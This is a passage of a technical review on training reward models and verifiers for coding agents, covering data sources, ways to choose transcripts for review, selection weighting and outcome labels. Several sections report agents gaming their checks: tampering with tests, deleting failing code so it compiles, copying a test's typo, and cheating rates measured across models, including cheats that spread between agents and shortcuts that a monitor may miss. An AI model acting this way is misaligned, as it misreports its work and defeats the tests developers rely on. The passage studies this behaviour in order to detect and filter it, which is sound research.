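The same effect in reverse may explain much of the 15.9-point gain. With only four runs from both models, the critic in that row already gained 14.8 points, compared with 3.9 and 2.6 when all four runs came from one model. Part of that gain could come from recognising the more successful model's style rather than judging the work. The comparison is rough because the columns don't cover exactly the same tasks, but anyone deploying a single agent should expect gains closer to the single-model figures.

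### How many runs, and from which benchmarks

Shum and colleagues also worked entirely with benchmark-style tasks, but on a much larger scale. They collected more than 400,000 runs, of which about 100,000 were usable. The rest included incomplete runs and runs with broken tool calls. Earlier verifiers of this kind had been trained on 2,636 and 3,321 runs. The researchers also removed every task that no agent had solved, because its tests might be unfair or its description too vague. Some of those tasks were probably just difficult, so the training data included few failures on the hardest tasks.

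They then trained reward models on random samples of between 500 and 100,000 runs. Best-of-N results sometimes got worse as N increased when the sample had fewer than about 5,000 runs, but generally improved when it had more than 20,000. Beyond 25,000 runs, best-of-N gained little, but the scores continued to become better calibrated. The calibration error fell from 0.481 with 500 runs to about 0.07 with 100,000.

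More candidates can hurt because a single failed run with a far too high score is enough for that run to be picked. Suppose a reward model scores 2% of failed runs far too high. The chance of at least one such mistake is 4% with two failed candidates and 33% with 20 (1 − 0.98²⁰).

Shum and colleagues also compared three sources of tasks: SWE-Gym, which Wang and colleagues used; SWE-smith, whose tasks were made by breaking working code; and SWE-rebench, whose software tasks were collected by an automated pipeline. The researchers tested the reward models on SWE-bench Verified runs by two models, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the larger Qwen3-Coder-Max.

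| Source of training runs | Flash: AUC | Flash: best-of-32 | Max: AUC | Max: best-of-32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-rebench | 0.814 | 61.2% | 0.774 | 71.8% |
| SWE-smith | 0.781 | 58.4% | 0.736 | 70.0% |
| SWE-Gym | 0.776 | 58.8% | 0.742 | 71.4% |
| SWE-Gym and SWE-smith | 0.813 | 60.2% | 0.772 | 72.0% |
| SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench | 0.802 | 61.0% | 0.762 | 71.2% |
| SWE-rebench and SWE-smith | 0.807 | 59.6% | 0.765 | 71.4% |
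| All three | 0.807 | 61.2% | 0.766 | 71.8% |

Combining SWE-Gym and SWE-smith raised the AUC almost to the level of SWE-rebench alone, while adding other sources to SWE-rebench lowered the AUC slightly. With all three, the best-of-32 result was the same as with SWE-rebench alone, and calibration was a little better. Mixing therefore helped with the weaker sources but did not clearly improve on the best one. The team's final mixture was mainly SWE-rebench runs, with some from the other two.

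### Real data or more data?

The OpenHands experiment seems to support using real data, though the critics trained on it could owe some of their advantage to volume. The benchmark-only critic had 4,238 runs from one source, while the others had about 35 times as many real segments.

The gap in training data is much smaller if we count only labelled examples. Only 4,266 of the real training segments had a label for surviving code. A success-only critic can't be trained on the rest, so even with the SWE-Gym runs included, it had about twice as many labelled examples as the benchmark-only critic. Its AUC on real outcomes was 0.65, compared with 0.45 for the benchmark-only critic. Doubling the data seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

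However, the critics were also trained on different labels. The benchmark-only critic was trained to predict whether tests would pass, but the evaluation measured how well it predicted whether code would survive, which the other critic had been trained to do. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of real runs from the effect of matching the training label to the evaluation.

Some evidence suggests that different behaviour succeeds on benchmarks and in real use. On the benchmarks, runs in which the agent kept repeating a failed action had a success rate 19 to 20 points lower than other runs. In real use, segments with such repetition had a success rate 6 points higher than other segments, perhaps because the agents were working on something the user cared about and kept returning to. Adding more benchmark runs would only strengthen the reward model's association between repetition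 and failure, which does not hold in real use.

Too little training data is a more plausible cause of the poor picks on SWE-bench. Shum and colleagues saw best-of-N get worse with fewer than 5,000 training runs, and the benchmark-only critic had fewer than that. Its success rate fell from 49.2% with two candidates to 45.6% with eight. Shum and colleagues' final reward model, trained only on benchmark-style tasks, raised Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6% on SWE-bench Verified, so benchmark data can clearly produce a good judge of benchmark runs. Pan and colleagues' older verifier, trained on 2,636 runs, reached 65.4% on the same test, which is below a random choice, but only slightly, and by far less than 12 points.

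A fairer way to compare the two sources would be to train one critic on 4,000 labelled segments from real use and another on 4,000 benchmark runs from many projects, then repeat the comparison at larger sizes. Testing Shum and colleagues' reward model on the OpenHands segments would also help. If a model trained on 100,000 benchmark runs still had an AUC near 0.5 on real outcomes, the amount of training data would no longer be a serious explanation for the poor score.

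### Runs from one model or several

On-policy data are runs by the policy, the model that the reward model will later score or train, and off-policy data are runs by other models. On-policy data contain the habits and mistakes that the reward model will have to score, but they go out of date as training changes the policy.

Shum and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy runs on SWE-rebench tasks. The on-policy runs came from the Qwen model whose runs the reward model would score, and the off-policy runs came from Claude Sonnet 4.

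| Model and measure | On-policy | Off-policy | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flash: AUC | 0.785 | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Flash: calibration error | 0.148 | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Flash: best-of-32 | 58.6% | 58.2% | 59.6% |
| Max: AUC | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.751 |
| Max: calibration error | 0.067 | 0.145 | 0.082 |
| Max: best-of-32 | 71.0% | 70.6% | 70.2% |

Mixed data gave the best AUC for both models and the best results on all three measures for Flash. For Max, mixed data gave the lowest best-of-32 result, and on-policy data gave better calibration. The best-of-32 differences are small, though. The gap between 71.0% and 70.2% is four of the 500 tasks, which could easily be due to chance. The AUC gains are better evidence for mixing because they are based on 16,000 runs and appear in both models.

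*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) tests variety more directly. Its system converts each action and observation into a list of numbers and learns to separate successful runs from failed ones. For a new task, it needs a few labelled runs, usually four successes and four failures. When trained on runs from one model, the system had an average AUC of 0.795 on runs from an unseen model. Training on runs from two models raised this to 0.835, close to the roughly 0.86 it reached on models whose runs it had trained on. Gill and colleagues credit the variety of models because the tasks stayed the same, although the second model also added runs.

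New kinds of task were a much bigger problem than new models. Gill and colleagues used benchmarks for customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis. Training on customer service alone gave an AUC of 0.745 on function calling, worse than the 0.807 scored by the same system with random weights. Training on all three areas lowered the AUC on customer service only slightly, from 0.923 to 0.908. These results suggest that developers should worry more about missing a type of task than about missing a model.

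A reward model trained on a weak agent's runs can sometimes help a stronger agent. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, trained a reward model only on runs by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, then used it to choose among five attempts by other models. This raised the average score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model over nine tasks by 12.6 points compared with a single attempt. For Qwen2.5-14B, the average rose by 7.2 points even though the score on one set of tool-use tasks fell from 80.0 to 48.3.

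Results from outside agent work are less encouraging for off-policy data. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) covers reward models that score single answers to reasoning problems. Training them on other models' answers improved their performance on held-out answers from the same models, but brought no improvement on the final tasks. This may not hold for agent runs, but it is a good reason to check a reward model on runs from the policy it will score.

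### Turning real requests into repeatable tasks

Shi and colleagues try to combine real requests with the control of a benchmark by rebuilding the situation in which a user made a request. Their agents recover files from the tool output in the transcript, fill in missing content and reconstruct the software environment. They then replay the recorded tool calls and compare the results with the originals. The average score was 0.9175, where 1 is a perfect match, and reviewers accepted 82.6% of the recovered sets of files. Other agents can then attempt the same request, which gives several runs to compare.

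Rebuilding the sessions also filters them. Shi and colleagues chose 300 sessions whose mix of tasks closely matched real traffic, all from users who had agreed to research use. They kept only 129 after further screening, which excluded trivial edits, tasks that depended on unavailable private files and tasks that needed remote services they couldn't reproduce. This data is therefore also likely to leave out companies' internal systems.

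Rebuilt tasks still lack a live user who can object or change direction. *SWE-Together* (2026) builds its tasks from recorded sessions and bases a simulated user's corrections on the original conversation. *UserSWE* (2026) uses simulated users whose opening requests and later turns follow patterns from 20,859 sessions with a company's internal coding assistant. Both were built to test agents, but the same approach could produce training runs with several requests and a known outcome. A reward model trained on those runs would depend on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones.

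### Choices for a builder

A developer who only needs to pick the best run on tasks with good tests can rely on benchmark runs. Shum and colleagues' results support using at least 20,000 runs, and more if the scores have to work as probabilities. One strong source may be enough, but a mixture is safer when the best source is unknown.

If the reward model will score real work, its training data should include real outcomes, even if there are only a few thousand. Collecting enough real outcomes to replace benchmarks would be hard. At the rate in the OpenHands data, 25,000 labels for surviving code would require about 700,000 segments, more than four times what Wang and colleagues had. Most developers will therefore have to combine scarce real labels with benchmark runs, rebuilt tasks or labels a language model can add to every segment.

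The best-supported option is to train on runs from the agent that the reward model will score, along with runs from other models. *Steer, Don't Solve* uses a single critic with six coding agents, which is convenient for anyone who changes models often. Each model should contribute both successes and failures. If most successes come from one model and most failures from another, the reward model can get good results just by learning to tell the models apart.

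Collecting more of the same deployment logs won't fill the gaps in them, so developers need other sources. Commercial customers can sometimes agree to share sessions, as Anthropic's Development Partner Program allows, but those who agree may not be typical. Developers can also write benchmark tasks that resemble the missing work, such as changes to a large private codebase or repairs that users don't yet trust an agent to make.

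## Choosing which transcripts to review

People can read only a small share of the runs that agents produce, and using language models to read them is expensive too. Wang and colleagues trained their smaller critic because labelling behaviour with a large language model was too slow and expensive at scale. Someone therefore has to choose which transcripts to review carefully.

A developer can pick transcripts at random, filter them by a simple property such as length, search them for signs of trouble, or pick the comparisons where the current reward model's predictions are least certain. Each method puts a different mix of successes and failures into the training data.

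### Random samples and length filters

A random sample has roughly the same mix of runs as the whole pool and needs no correction. However, reviewers spend most of their time reading ordinary runs and see little rare behaviour, as with the three or so cases of test tampering in 300 runs.

Length is an obvious first filter. In coding, longer and more variable runs are often failures, according to earlier work cited in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026). A minimum length therefore raises the share of failures in the sample, and a maximum lowers it. In the leap-year task, a maximum of 15 steps would exclude C, leaving D, the run with the honest closing message, as the only recorded failure.

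A length limit can unintentionally skew a sample. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an analysis of how errors enter agent runs, includes eight transcripts from one collection that are mostly short because of a length cap. The paper's two larger samples had median lengths close to those of the collections they came from, at 33 steps against 32.5 and 9 against 10. Developers can easily make the same comparison for any property they have on record, such as the model, the tools used or the outcome.

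### Behavioural signals

*Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) describes a way to search every transcript for patterns that suggest it is worth reading. Simple rules detect the patterns without calling a language model, so the search takes very little compute.

| Group | Signal | What it marks | How the rules detect it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interaction | Misalignment | The user rephrases, corrects or repeats a request | Typical phrases, and similar messages close together |
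| Interaction | Stagnation | The conversation continues without progress | Near-identical messages from one speaker, or unusual length |
| Interaction | Disengagement | The user gives up or asks for a human | Typical phrases, and signs that the user has left |
| Interaction | Satisfaction | The user gives thanks or confirms success | Typical phrases |
| Execution | Failure | A tool call achieves nothing useful | Empty or unhelpful results, linked to the call that caused them |
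| Execution | Loop | The agent keeps acting without progress | Repeated calls with the same or steadily changing inputs, or repeated cycles of several tools |
| Environment | Exhaustion | An outage, a rate limit or a full context window | Error and limit messages in the tool output |

"Misalignment" here means only that the user and the agent have misunderstood each other. The phrase matching allows for typing errors. A signal doesn't measure how well the agent did, because an agent can loop for a while and still solve the task, and a user can correct an agent that did nothing wrong.

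Chen and colleagues use interaction and execution signals to find possible training data, but use environment signals only to diagnose faults in the system. Suppose an agent fixes a bug correctly, but an outage stops the tests from running, so the run counts as a failure. Using this run as the rejected example in a pair would teach a reward model to score a correct fix lower. If outages mostly affected one tool, the reward model could also learn to penalise using that tool.

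*OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-use agents, applies the same principle. An automatic filter discards runs with network failures, frozen programs or persistent anti-bot blocks before anyone labels them. This also reduces the work of labelling and checking, which still took about 800 hours.

It isn't always clear whether the agent or the environment caused a failure. A full context window counts as an environment problem, but an agent can fill the window itself by opening huge files unnecessarily. Chen and colleagues classify such events by their main cause. Wang and colleagues label external failures separately from those the agent's earlier actions caused, so a developer can discard only the external ones.

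### A blinded test of the signals

Chen and colleagues tested the signals on public runs from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents help simulated airline and retail customers. They picked 100 runs with each of three methods: at random, by requiring at least ten user messages, and by a combined score from the interaction and execution signals. Three experts read all 300 runs in shuffled order, without knowing which method had picked each one. A run counted as informative if at least two experts thought it gave a developer enough evidence for a plausible idea about how to improve the agent.

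| Method | Informative | Share of failures in sample | Informative among failures | Informative among successes | Informative after reweighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 54% | 37% | 75.7% | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| At least ten user messages | 74% | 70% | 84.3% | 50.0% | 62.7% |
| Signals | 82% | 52% | 96.2% | 66.7% | 77.6% |

Signals clearly beat random selection. If the rates held elsewhere, a developer who read 300 runs would find about 246 informative ones instead of 162. Their eight-point lead over the length filter was not statistically significant (p = 0.232), so the headline figures don't show that signals are better than picking long conversations.

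The length filter, however, got much of its high rate by picking failures, which are more often informative whatever the method. To remove this advantage, Chen and colleagues recalculated each rate as if every sample had the mix of the random one, 63% successes and 37% failures, which serves as an estimate of the mix in the pool:

adjusted rate = 0.63 × rate among successes + 0.37 × rate among failures

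This gives 0.63 × 66.7% + 0.37 × 96.2% = 77.6% for signals and 0.63 × 50.0% + 0.37 × 84.3% = 62.7% for the length filter. The length filter's lead over random selection shrinks from 20 points to 8.7, while the lead for signals shrinks only from 28 to 23.6. Selecting by signals therefore seems to yield more informative runs among both successes and failures.

The reweighting also makes the comparison less certain, because the length filter's sample had only 30 successes, which now account for 63% of its result. By a rough calculation, the adjusted gap of 14.9 points between signals and the length filter is about twice its standard error, which is borderline evidence of a real difference.

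The annotators often disagreed about which runs were informative. The strictest judged 57% of runs informative and the most generous 74%. Their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC1, was 0.477, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The share of runs judged informative also depended on the type of task. On airline tasks, it was between 86% and 96% for all three methods, while on retail tasks it was 35% for random selection, 66% for the length filter and 78% for signals.

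### Informative runs may not make good training data

Chen and colleagues did not train a reward model, and a run that is informative to a developer may not be useful for training one. A developer may need to see a problem only once to fix it, but a reward model needs many examples of it, along with comparable runs in which the agent did better.

Selecting runs with the signals yielded few such better runs. Annotators classed 49 of the 82 informative runs selected this way as having a problem with actions or tools, 31 as having a problem with the conversation, and only two as examples of success. Chen and colleagues suggest creating the missing half of each pair by writing a different continuation of the selected run, but leave this for future work.

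Nearly 59% of the successful runs in the random sample were uninformative to a developer, but a verifier still needs ordinary runs like these to learn what success normally looks like. If it is trained only on unusual successes, it may score an uneventful one incorrectly.

Signals also miss failures that look normal. In the leap-year task, the rules would probably flag C for its repeated edits but could easily miss B, which is short and ends with a confident message that gives the user no immediate reason to complain. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend also checking the outcome.

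### Choosing comparisons the reward model is unsure about

Active selection uses the reward model to choose which comparisons people label. The developer trains a first version, has it predict the results of many possible comparisons, sends raters those with the least certain predictions, and then trains again. The imitation library can do this with pieces of runs. It draws more random pairs than it needs and keeps the most uncertain ones. With an oversampling factor of 1, the library keeps every pair it draws, so the selection is random.

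Pairs of runs that are nearly tied seem attractive because their labels carry the most information. In the Bradley-Terry model, one label gives p(1 − p) of information about the difference in scores, where p is the probability that the first run wins. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.9. Another approach is to look for pairs on which several reward models disagree, which Christiano and colleagues tried with mixed success.

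Results from chat data are mixed. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that reward models trained on data chosen by its method picked better replies out of eight than reward models trained on data chosen by other methods. The size of the gain depended on which method it was compared with.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared more methods in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They generated replies with 30 language models, used each method to choose one pair of replies per prompt, and had a language model label the pairs. The table shows how much training on each resulting dataset improved the same starting model, as a reward model and as a chat model trained with DPO.

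| Method | Pair it looks for | Reward-model gain | Chat-model gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Any two replies | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain comparison | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| DTS | Two replies that may both be the best | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| DRTS | One probably good reply and one probably bad | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible gap in quality | 0.339 | 0.120 |

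In Melikidze and colleagues' reward-model results, picking the most uncertain pairs was no better than picking at random, given that they treat differences below 0.02 as noise. Picking pairs with a large gap in quality worked better, probably because the judge could label them more reliably. DTS often paired two strong replies and did worse than random selection.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit from active selection when training chat models with DPO. The method selected prompts on which the model was uncertain, then response pairs with a large predicted gap. It did not significantly improve win rate over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some collapses in general ability in the small model Gemma-2B. The largest model tested had seven billion parameters.

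The two studies' results may differ because Melikidze and colleagues could choose among replies from 30 models of very different quality, while Oh and colleagues chose among replies from the model they were training. If so, active selection should help more with runs from several agents than with repeated runs of one agent, though neither study tested it on agent runs.

A reward model may also be uncertain about a pair of agent runs because both are equally bad. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *PRIMT* that early robot runs are often so poor that raters can't meaningfully compare them. At 40 minutes per pair, sending such pairs to people would waste a lot of their time.

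Finding uncertain pairs also means scoring far more long transcripts than people will read. The outcome predictor of Gill and colleagues might reduce this work. It can abstain when it is unsure, and those runs could be good candidates for review. However, Gill and colleagues used it to stop runs early, not to choose transcripts.

### How follow-up messages skew the sample

Developers may prefer sessions in which the user wrote again after the agent finished, because the reply can help show how well the agent did. But users are more likely to write again when something has gone wrong. Suppose 30% of 1,000 sessions fail, and users write again after 40% of failures but only 10% of successes. Then 120 of the 190 sessions with a follow-up are failures, about 63%, compared with 30% of all sessions.

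| Outcome | Sessions | Chance of a follow-up | Sessions with a follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure | 300 | 40% | 120 |
| Success | 700 | 10% | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 19% | 190 |

Of the 190 sessions with a follow-up, 120 (63%) are failures. A verifier trained only on these sessions would learn a failure rate about twice the true rate, even if every label were correct.

Sessions with follow-ups also differ in other ways. *PersonaForge* (2026), which builds simulated users from real sessions with agents, reports an average of 99.3 tool calls in sessions with several user messages and 9.6 in sessions with one. Users pointed out errors in 38.7% of the multi-message sessions, 19.4 times the rate in single-message sessions. Part of that difference is inevitable, because a user who writes only once can't respond to what the agent does afterward.

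Treating a user's silence as satisfaction would mislabel some failures as successes. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 coding sessions that a language model had rated least successful. In many of them, the user interrupted the agent and ended the session before getting anything useful. A rule that requires a follow-up would leave these failures out.

A user's silence isn't a reliable sign of failure either. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, trained reward models on simulated signs of approval, such as a user copying a reply. Treating every uncopied reply as bad gave an R² of 0.55 on one dataset, where 1 would mean perfect prediction of the true preferences. Their method, which adjusts for satisfied users who do nothing and for some replies drawing reactions more often than others, reached 0.79. Removing either adjustment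 lowered this to between 0.64 and 0.69.

### Correcting the mix with inverse probabilities

A developer who knows each run's probability of selection, π, can restore the original mix by giving each run a weight of 1/π. In the example, a failed session with a follow-up gets a weight of 1/0.4 = 2.5 and a successful one gets 1/0.1 = 10. The 120 failures then count as 300 and the 70 successes as 700, so the failure rate returns to 30%.

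The same weights can go into the training loss:

weighted loss = Σ (lossᵢ / πᵢ) / Σ (1 / πᵢ)

For preference pairs, π is the probability that the whole pair enters the data. If the two sessions in a pair enter independently, a success paired with a failure has a probability of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 and a weight of 25, while a pair of successes has a weight of 100. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of weighting to rank language models from human votes. Without the weighting, the final ranking can depend on which pairs the evaluator chose to compare, however many votes the evaluator collects.

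Weighting also works for active selection. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, 2008) points out that some active learners may never find the best predictor, even with unlimited labels, because they train on a skewed sample. If the learner instead picks examples at random with probabilities it sets, the exact weights needed to correct the skew can be calculated from those probabilities (*On the reusability of samples in active learning*, 2022). A rule that always takes the highest-scoring runs doesn't allow this, because it gives every other run no chance of being selected.

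Weighting transcripts to correct for how they were selected does not always produce a better reward model. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) found that the bias from active selection can harm simple models such as linear regression but sometimes helps neural networks generalise. Reward models are neural networks, so it makes sense to train one with these transcript weights and one without, then compare them on a random sample of transcripts.

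### When the weights fail

The example assumes that the developer knows how often failures and successes draw follow-ups. In practice, the logs may show only that 19% of all sessions draw them. Every session would then get the same weight, about 5.3, and failures would still make up 63% of the weighted data.

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) measured how much this matters. They took chat replies that GPT-4 had already scored, simulated users who rated only some of them, and used those ratings to estimate the share of good replies, which was actually 62.5%. They weighted the ratings using each topic's feedback rate. When the chance of feedback depended only on the topic, the weighted estimate was off by 0.2 percentage points. When dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond, it was off by 24.6 points, while the unweighted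 average was off by 36.3.

A more complex model reduced the error to 7.7 points. It started from rough assumptions about how often satisfied users respond and how much more often dissatisfied users do. Its 95% interval for the share of good replies was still wide, from 38% to 72%. When satisfaction did not affect how likely users were to give feedback, the same assumptions made the estimate worse, with an error of 12.5 points.

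Weighting cannot make up for a type of run that never enters the sample. Suppose that in 100 of the 300 failed sessions the user leaves without writing again, while 60% of the other 200 draw a follow-up. Failures as a group still have a 40% chance of drawing a follow-up, so the weights still give the right number of them. But the weighted data includes only failures that the user stayed to discuss, and none of the 100 abandoned sessions.

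Very small selection probabilities also magnify labeling errors. A run with a 1% chance of selection gets a weight of 100, so one wrong label counts a hundred times. Even moderate weights lose some information. The 190 weighted sessions are equivalent to about 129 equally weighted ones, according to a standard formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw².

A developer can collect more labels where the logs have few, instead of relying on large weights. *The Label Complexity of Active Learning from Observational Data* (2019) recommends this because predictions are least certain in those cases. In the example, the developer would read more of the sessions that had no follow-up.

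### Keeping a random slice

Developers should always pick some of the runs they read at random from the whole pool. Suppose signals flag 2,000 of 10,000 runs, and there is time to read about 300. The developer could read 100 runs picked at random from all 10,000 and 200 picked at random from those flagged. An unflagged run then has a 1% chance of selection and a weight of 100. A flagged run can be picked in either sample, so its chance is 1 − 0.99 × 0.90 = 10.9% and its weight is about 9.2.

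The random slice would contain about 80 unflagged runs. These would give the developer a chance to notice failures that the signals miss, such as run B, and would supply ordinary successes for training. If the developer read only flagged runs, none of the 8,000 unflagged runs could be selected, and no weighting of the sample could make it represent them.

A random slice can also provide the follow-up rates missing from the logs. In the earlier example, 200 random sessions would contain about 60 failures and 140 successes. If readers found follow-ups in 24 of the failures and 14 of the successes, the developer would estimate the rates at 40% and 10%. These estimates are rough, and the 10% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the right weight for a success could easily be anything from 8 to 13.

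Sargent and colleagues proved that some random sampling has to continue for their rankings to remain reliable, unless the language model that predicts human votes is perfect. Better predictions reduce the amount needed. Their result concerns rankings of models, but the same problem arises with agent runs, because a developer can't measure what a selection rule misses by reading only the runs it selects.

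Each transcript's selection probability should be stored with it, because working it out later may be impossible. For the main sample in *Harness-Bench* (2026), which tests the software that connects models to their tools, the team picked 80 runs from each combination of model and software. Of these, 20 had full marks and 60 did not, and the 60 were spread across lower score bands where possible. The team recorded the group each run came from and its probability of selection. If one combination had 200 runs with full marks, each of the 20 selected would have a selection probability of 10% and so a weight of 10.

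## Deciding which run counts as better

Each preference pair needs a label showing which run is better. The label can come from automatic tests, the people who use the agent, or judges and raters who read transcripts. These sources can disagree. In the leap-year task, run B beats run D under the project's own tests, ties with it under hidden tests, and would probably lose to it if a person read both transcripts. Each source also covers only some runs, so the choice of source limits which transcripts a developer can label.

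### Wrong work that passes and correct work that fails

A false pass is a wrong solution that passes the tests, such as run B. A false failure is a correct solution that fails them.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a common way to build coding tasks with tests. Software takes a change that a project has accepted and separates the fix from the tests that came with it. It then restores the old code and gives an agent the original problem report. The tests must fail on the old code and pass once the original fix is applied. This confirms that the tests can detect the original fix, but not that they check the behavior requested in the problem report.

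Suppose 400 of 1,000 runs are correct, and the tests pass 95% of the correct runs and 15% of the wrong ones. Then 470 runs pass, 90 of them wrong, and 530 fail, 20 of them correct. If the developer pairs random passing runs with random failing ones, the pairs look like this:

| Chosen run | Rejected run | Share of pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Wrong | 77.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18.4% |
| Correct | Correct | 3.1% |
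| Wrong | Correct | 0.7% |

Fully reversed pairs are rare. The 18.4% of pairs in which both runs are wrong are a bigger problem, because the chosen run may be better only at passing the tests.

Weaker checks let through more false passes. In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) trained agents to repair code that no longer compiled. A correct repair must compile, but an agent can also make code compile by deleting the part that causes the error. When the researchers rewarded only compiling, the compile rate rose early and then fell back, and the repairs did not become more correct.

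They then gave each run one of three scores: 0 if the code did not compile, 0.5 if it only compiled, and 1 if a language model also judged the repair equivalent to the developer's own. About 30% of runs during training scored 0.5, and a label that recorded only whether the code compiled would have counted all of them as successes.

Three grades also allow more pairs, but some of these are risky. A run that deletes the failing code scores 0.5, while an honest attempt that doesn't compile scores 0. If a developer turns the grades into preference pairs, the run that deletes the code is chosen over the honest attempt, much as B is chosen over D.

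### Screening the tasks

The Qwen Team built an agent that screens tasks before they enter training. It explores the code, runs commands and reads the tests, then judges whether the request is clear enough to act on and whether the tests match it. Some requests were only a few words long or referred to private chats. Some tests checked something unrelated to the request, and others required output that included a typo.

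When a test has a typo in the word it checks for, every agent that spells the word correctly fails. If one agent reads the test and copies the typo, its run is the only one that passes, so it becomes the chosen run in every pair from that task. If no agent does this, all the runs fail and the task yields no pairs.

The screening agent was good at judging clarity but less reliable at judging whether tests matched requests. When it could consult worked examples and the original fix, human annotators agreed with 76% of its "matching" labels, and it found 87% of the tasks they considered matching. Screening would therefore still keep some bad tests and discard some good ones. Even so, training on the screened tasks improved an agent's results on two coding benchmarks and left them about the same on a third.

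Tasks that no agent had solved were much more likely to have unclear requests or mismatched tests. This partly supports Shum and colleagues' decision to remove every unsolved task, though screening is more precise because it can keep difficult but fair tasks.

### Shortcuts among the passing runs

An agent that takes a shortcut can still pass a well-matched test. The Qwen Team reviewed runs by its Qwen-Turbo model for behaviour such as retrieving an existing solution or tampering with tests. The team had already removed some known opportunities for this, for example by hiding later changes in the project's history. Overall, 60.0% of the runs passed.

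Runs in which the agent retrieved an existing solution passed more often (72.3%), while runs with test tampering (47.3%) and runs in which the agent fitted its code to the visible tests (51.6%) passed less often. These are only associations. Agents may tamper mostly on tasks they can't solve, so the low pass rate doesn't show that tampering is ineffective.

The effect on preference pairs depends on how common each behaviour is among passing and failing runs. Retrieval occurred in 4.32% of all runs, or 5.2% of passing runs and 3.0% of failing ones. Test tampering occurred in 3.69% of all runs, or 2.9% of passing runs and 4.9% of failing ones. If passing and failing runs were paired at random, retrieval would therefore appear more often on the chosen side and tampering more often on the rejected side. But in about 2.8% of pairs, the chosen run would still contain tampering while the rejected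 run did not.

The tests' reliability also changes as the agent learns. The Qwen Team trained one version of Qwen-Turbo on test results alone and another with a monitor that penalised suspected shortcuts. On SWE-bench Verified, the version trained without the monitor passed in 77.8% of runs, but the monitor flagged more than half of those passes. The version trained with the monitor passed in 65.7% of runs, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of those passes. Because the same monitor supplied both the penalties and the measurements, both versions could still take shortcuts it doesn't cover.

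### Cheating rates differ between models

A developer who collects runs from several models will get very different amounts of cheating from each. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that the cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries the agent should respect.

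| Model | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 runs each from Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the agents cheat at these rates. Then 8 Astra runs and 628 Flash runs will contain cheating. If the cheating gets past the tests, nearly all the false passes it causes will come from Flash. If the developer finds and removes the runs with cheating, the mix of models will also change, with 992 runs left from Astra and only 372 from Flash.

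In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of attempts passed without cheating, so 37.1% of passes involved cheating. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. A developer can therefore reduce false passes by changing the agent's instructions, but still has to check for them. These rates won't carry over exactly to other tasks.

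Cheating can also spread if agents see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". Runs from agents that share a workspace are therefore not independent samples, and one early cheat can account for a large share of the passing runs.

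### Code that survives and changes that merge

In real use, there are often no tests that settle whether the agent succeeded, but the user's later actions can help. Wang and colleagues used two such outcomes for the OpenHands coding agent. One is whether the project merged the pull request, a proposed set of changes that the project's maintainers review. The other is code survival, the fraction of the agent's lines that remain in the final merged change:

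survival(s) = Σ lines_in_final(c) / Σ lines_total(c)

Both sums run over the commits c that the software can trace to segment s, and they count added and modified lines.

Suppose an agent makes two commits in one segment. The first has 40 lines, of which 36 remain in the final change. The second has 10 lines, and the user removes them all. The survival rate is 36/50 = 0.72, so the segment is a success if the rule requires at least half the code to survive, but a failure if it requires all of it. If the project merges the pull request, the merge label is also a success.

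Survival weights every line equally. If the user deletes the two lines that contain the agent's faulty fix and keeps 48 lines of comments, survival is 0.96. A correct fix can score low if a colleague later rewrites it in a different style. Run B could score 1 if nobody notices the changed test before the merge.

Merge labels are cruder, because every segment linked to a pull request gets the same label. If an agent writes bad code in one segment and replaces it in the next, both segments count as successes if the project merges the result. The user may also have fixed the agent's work before the merge.

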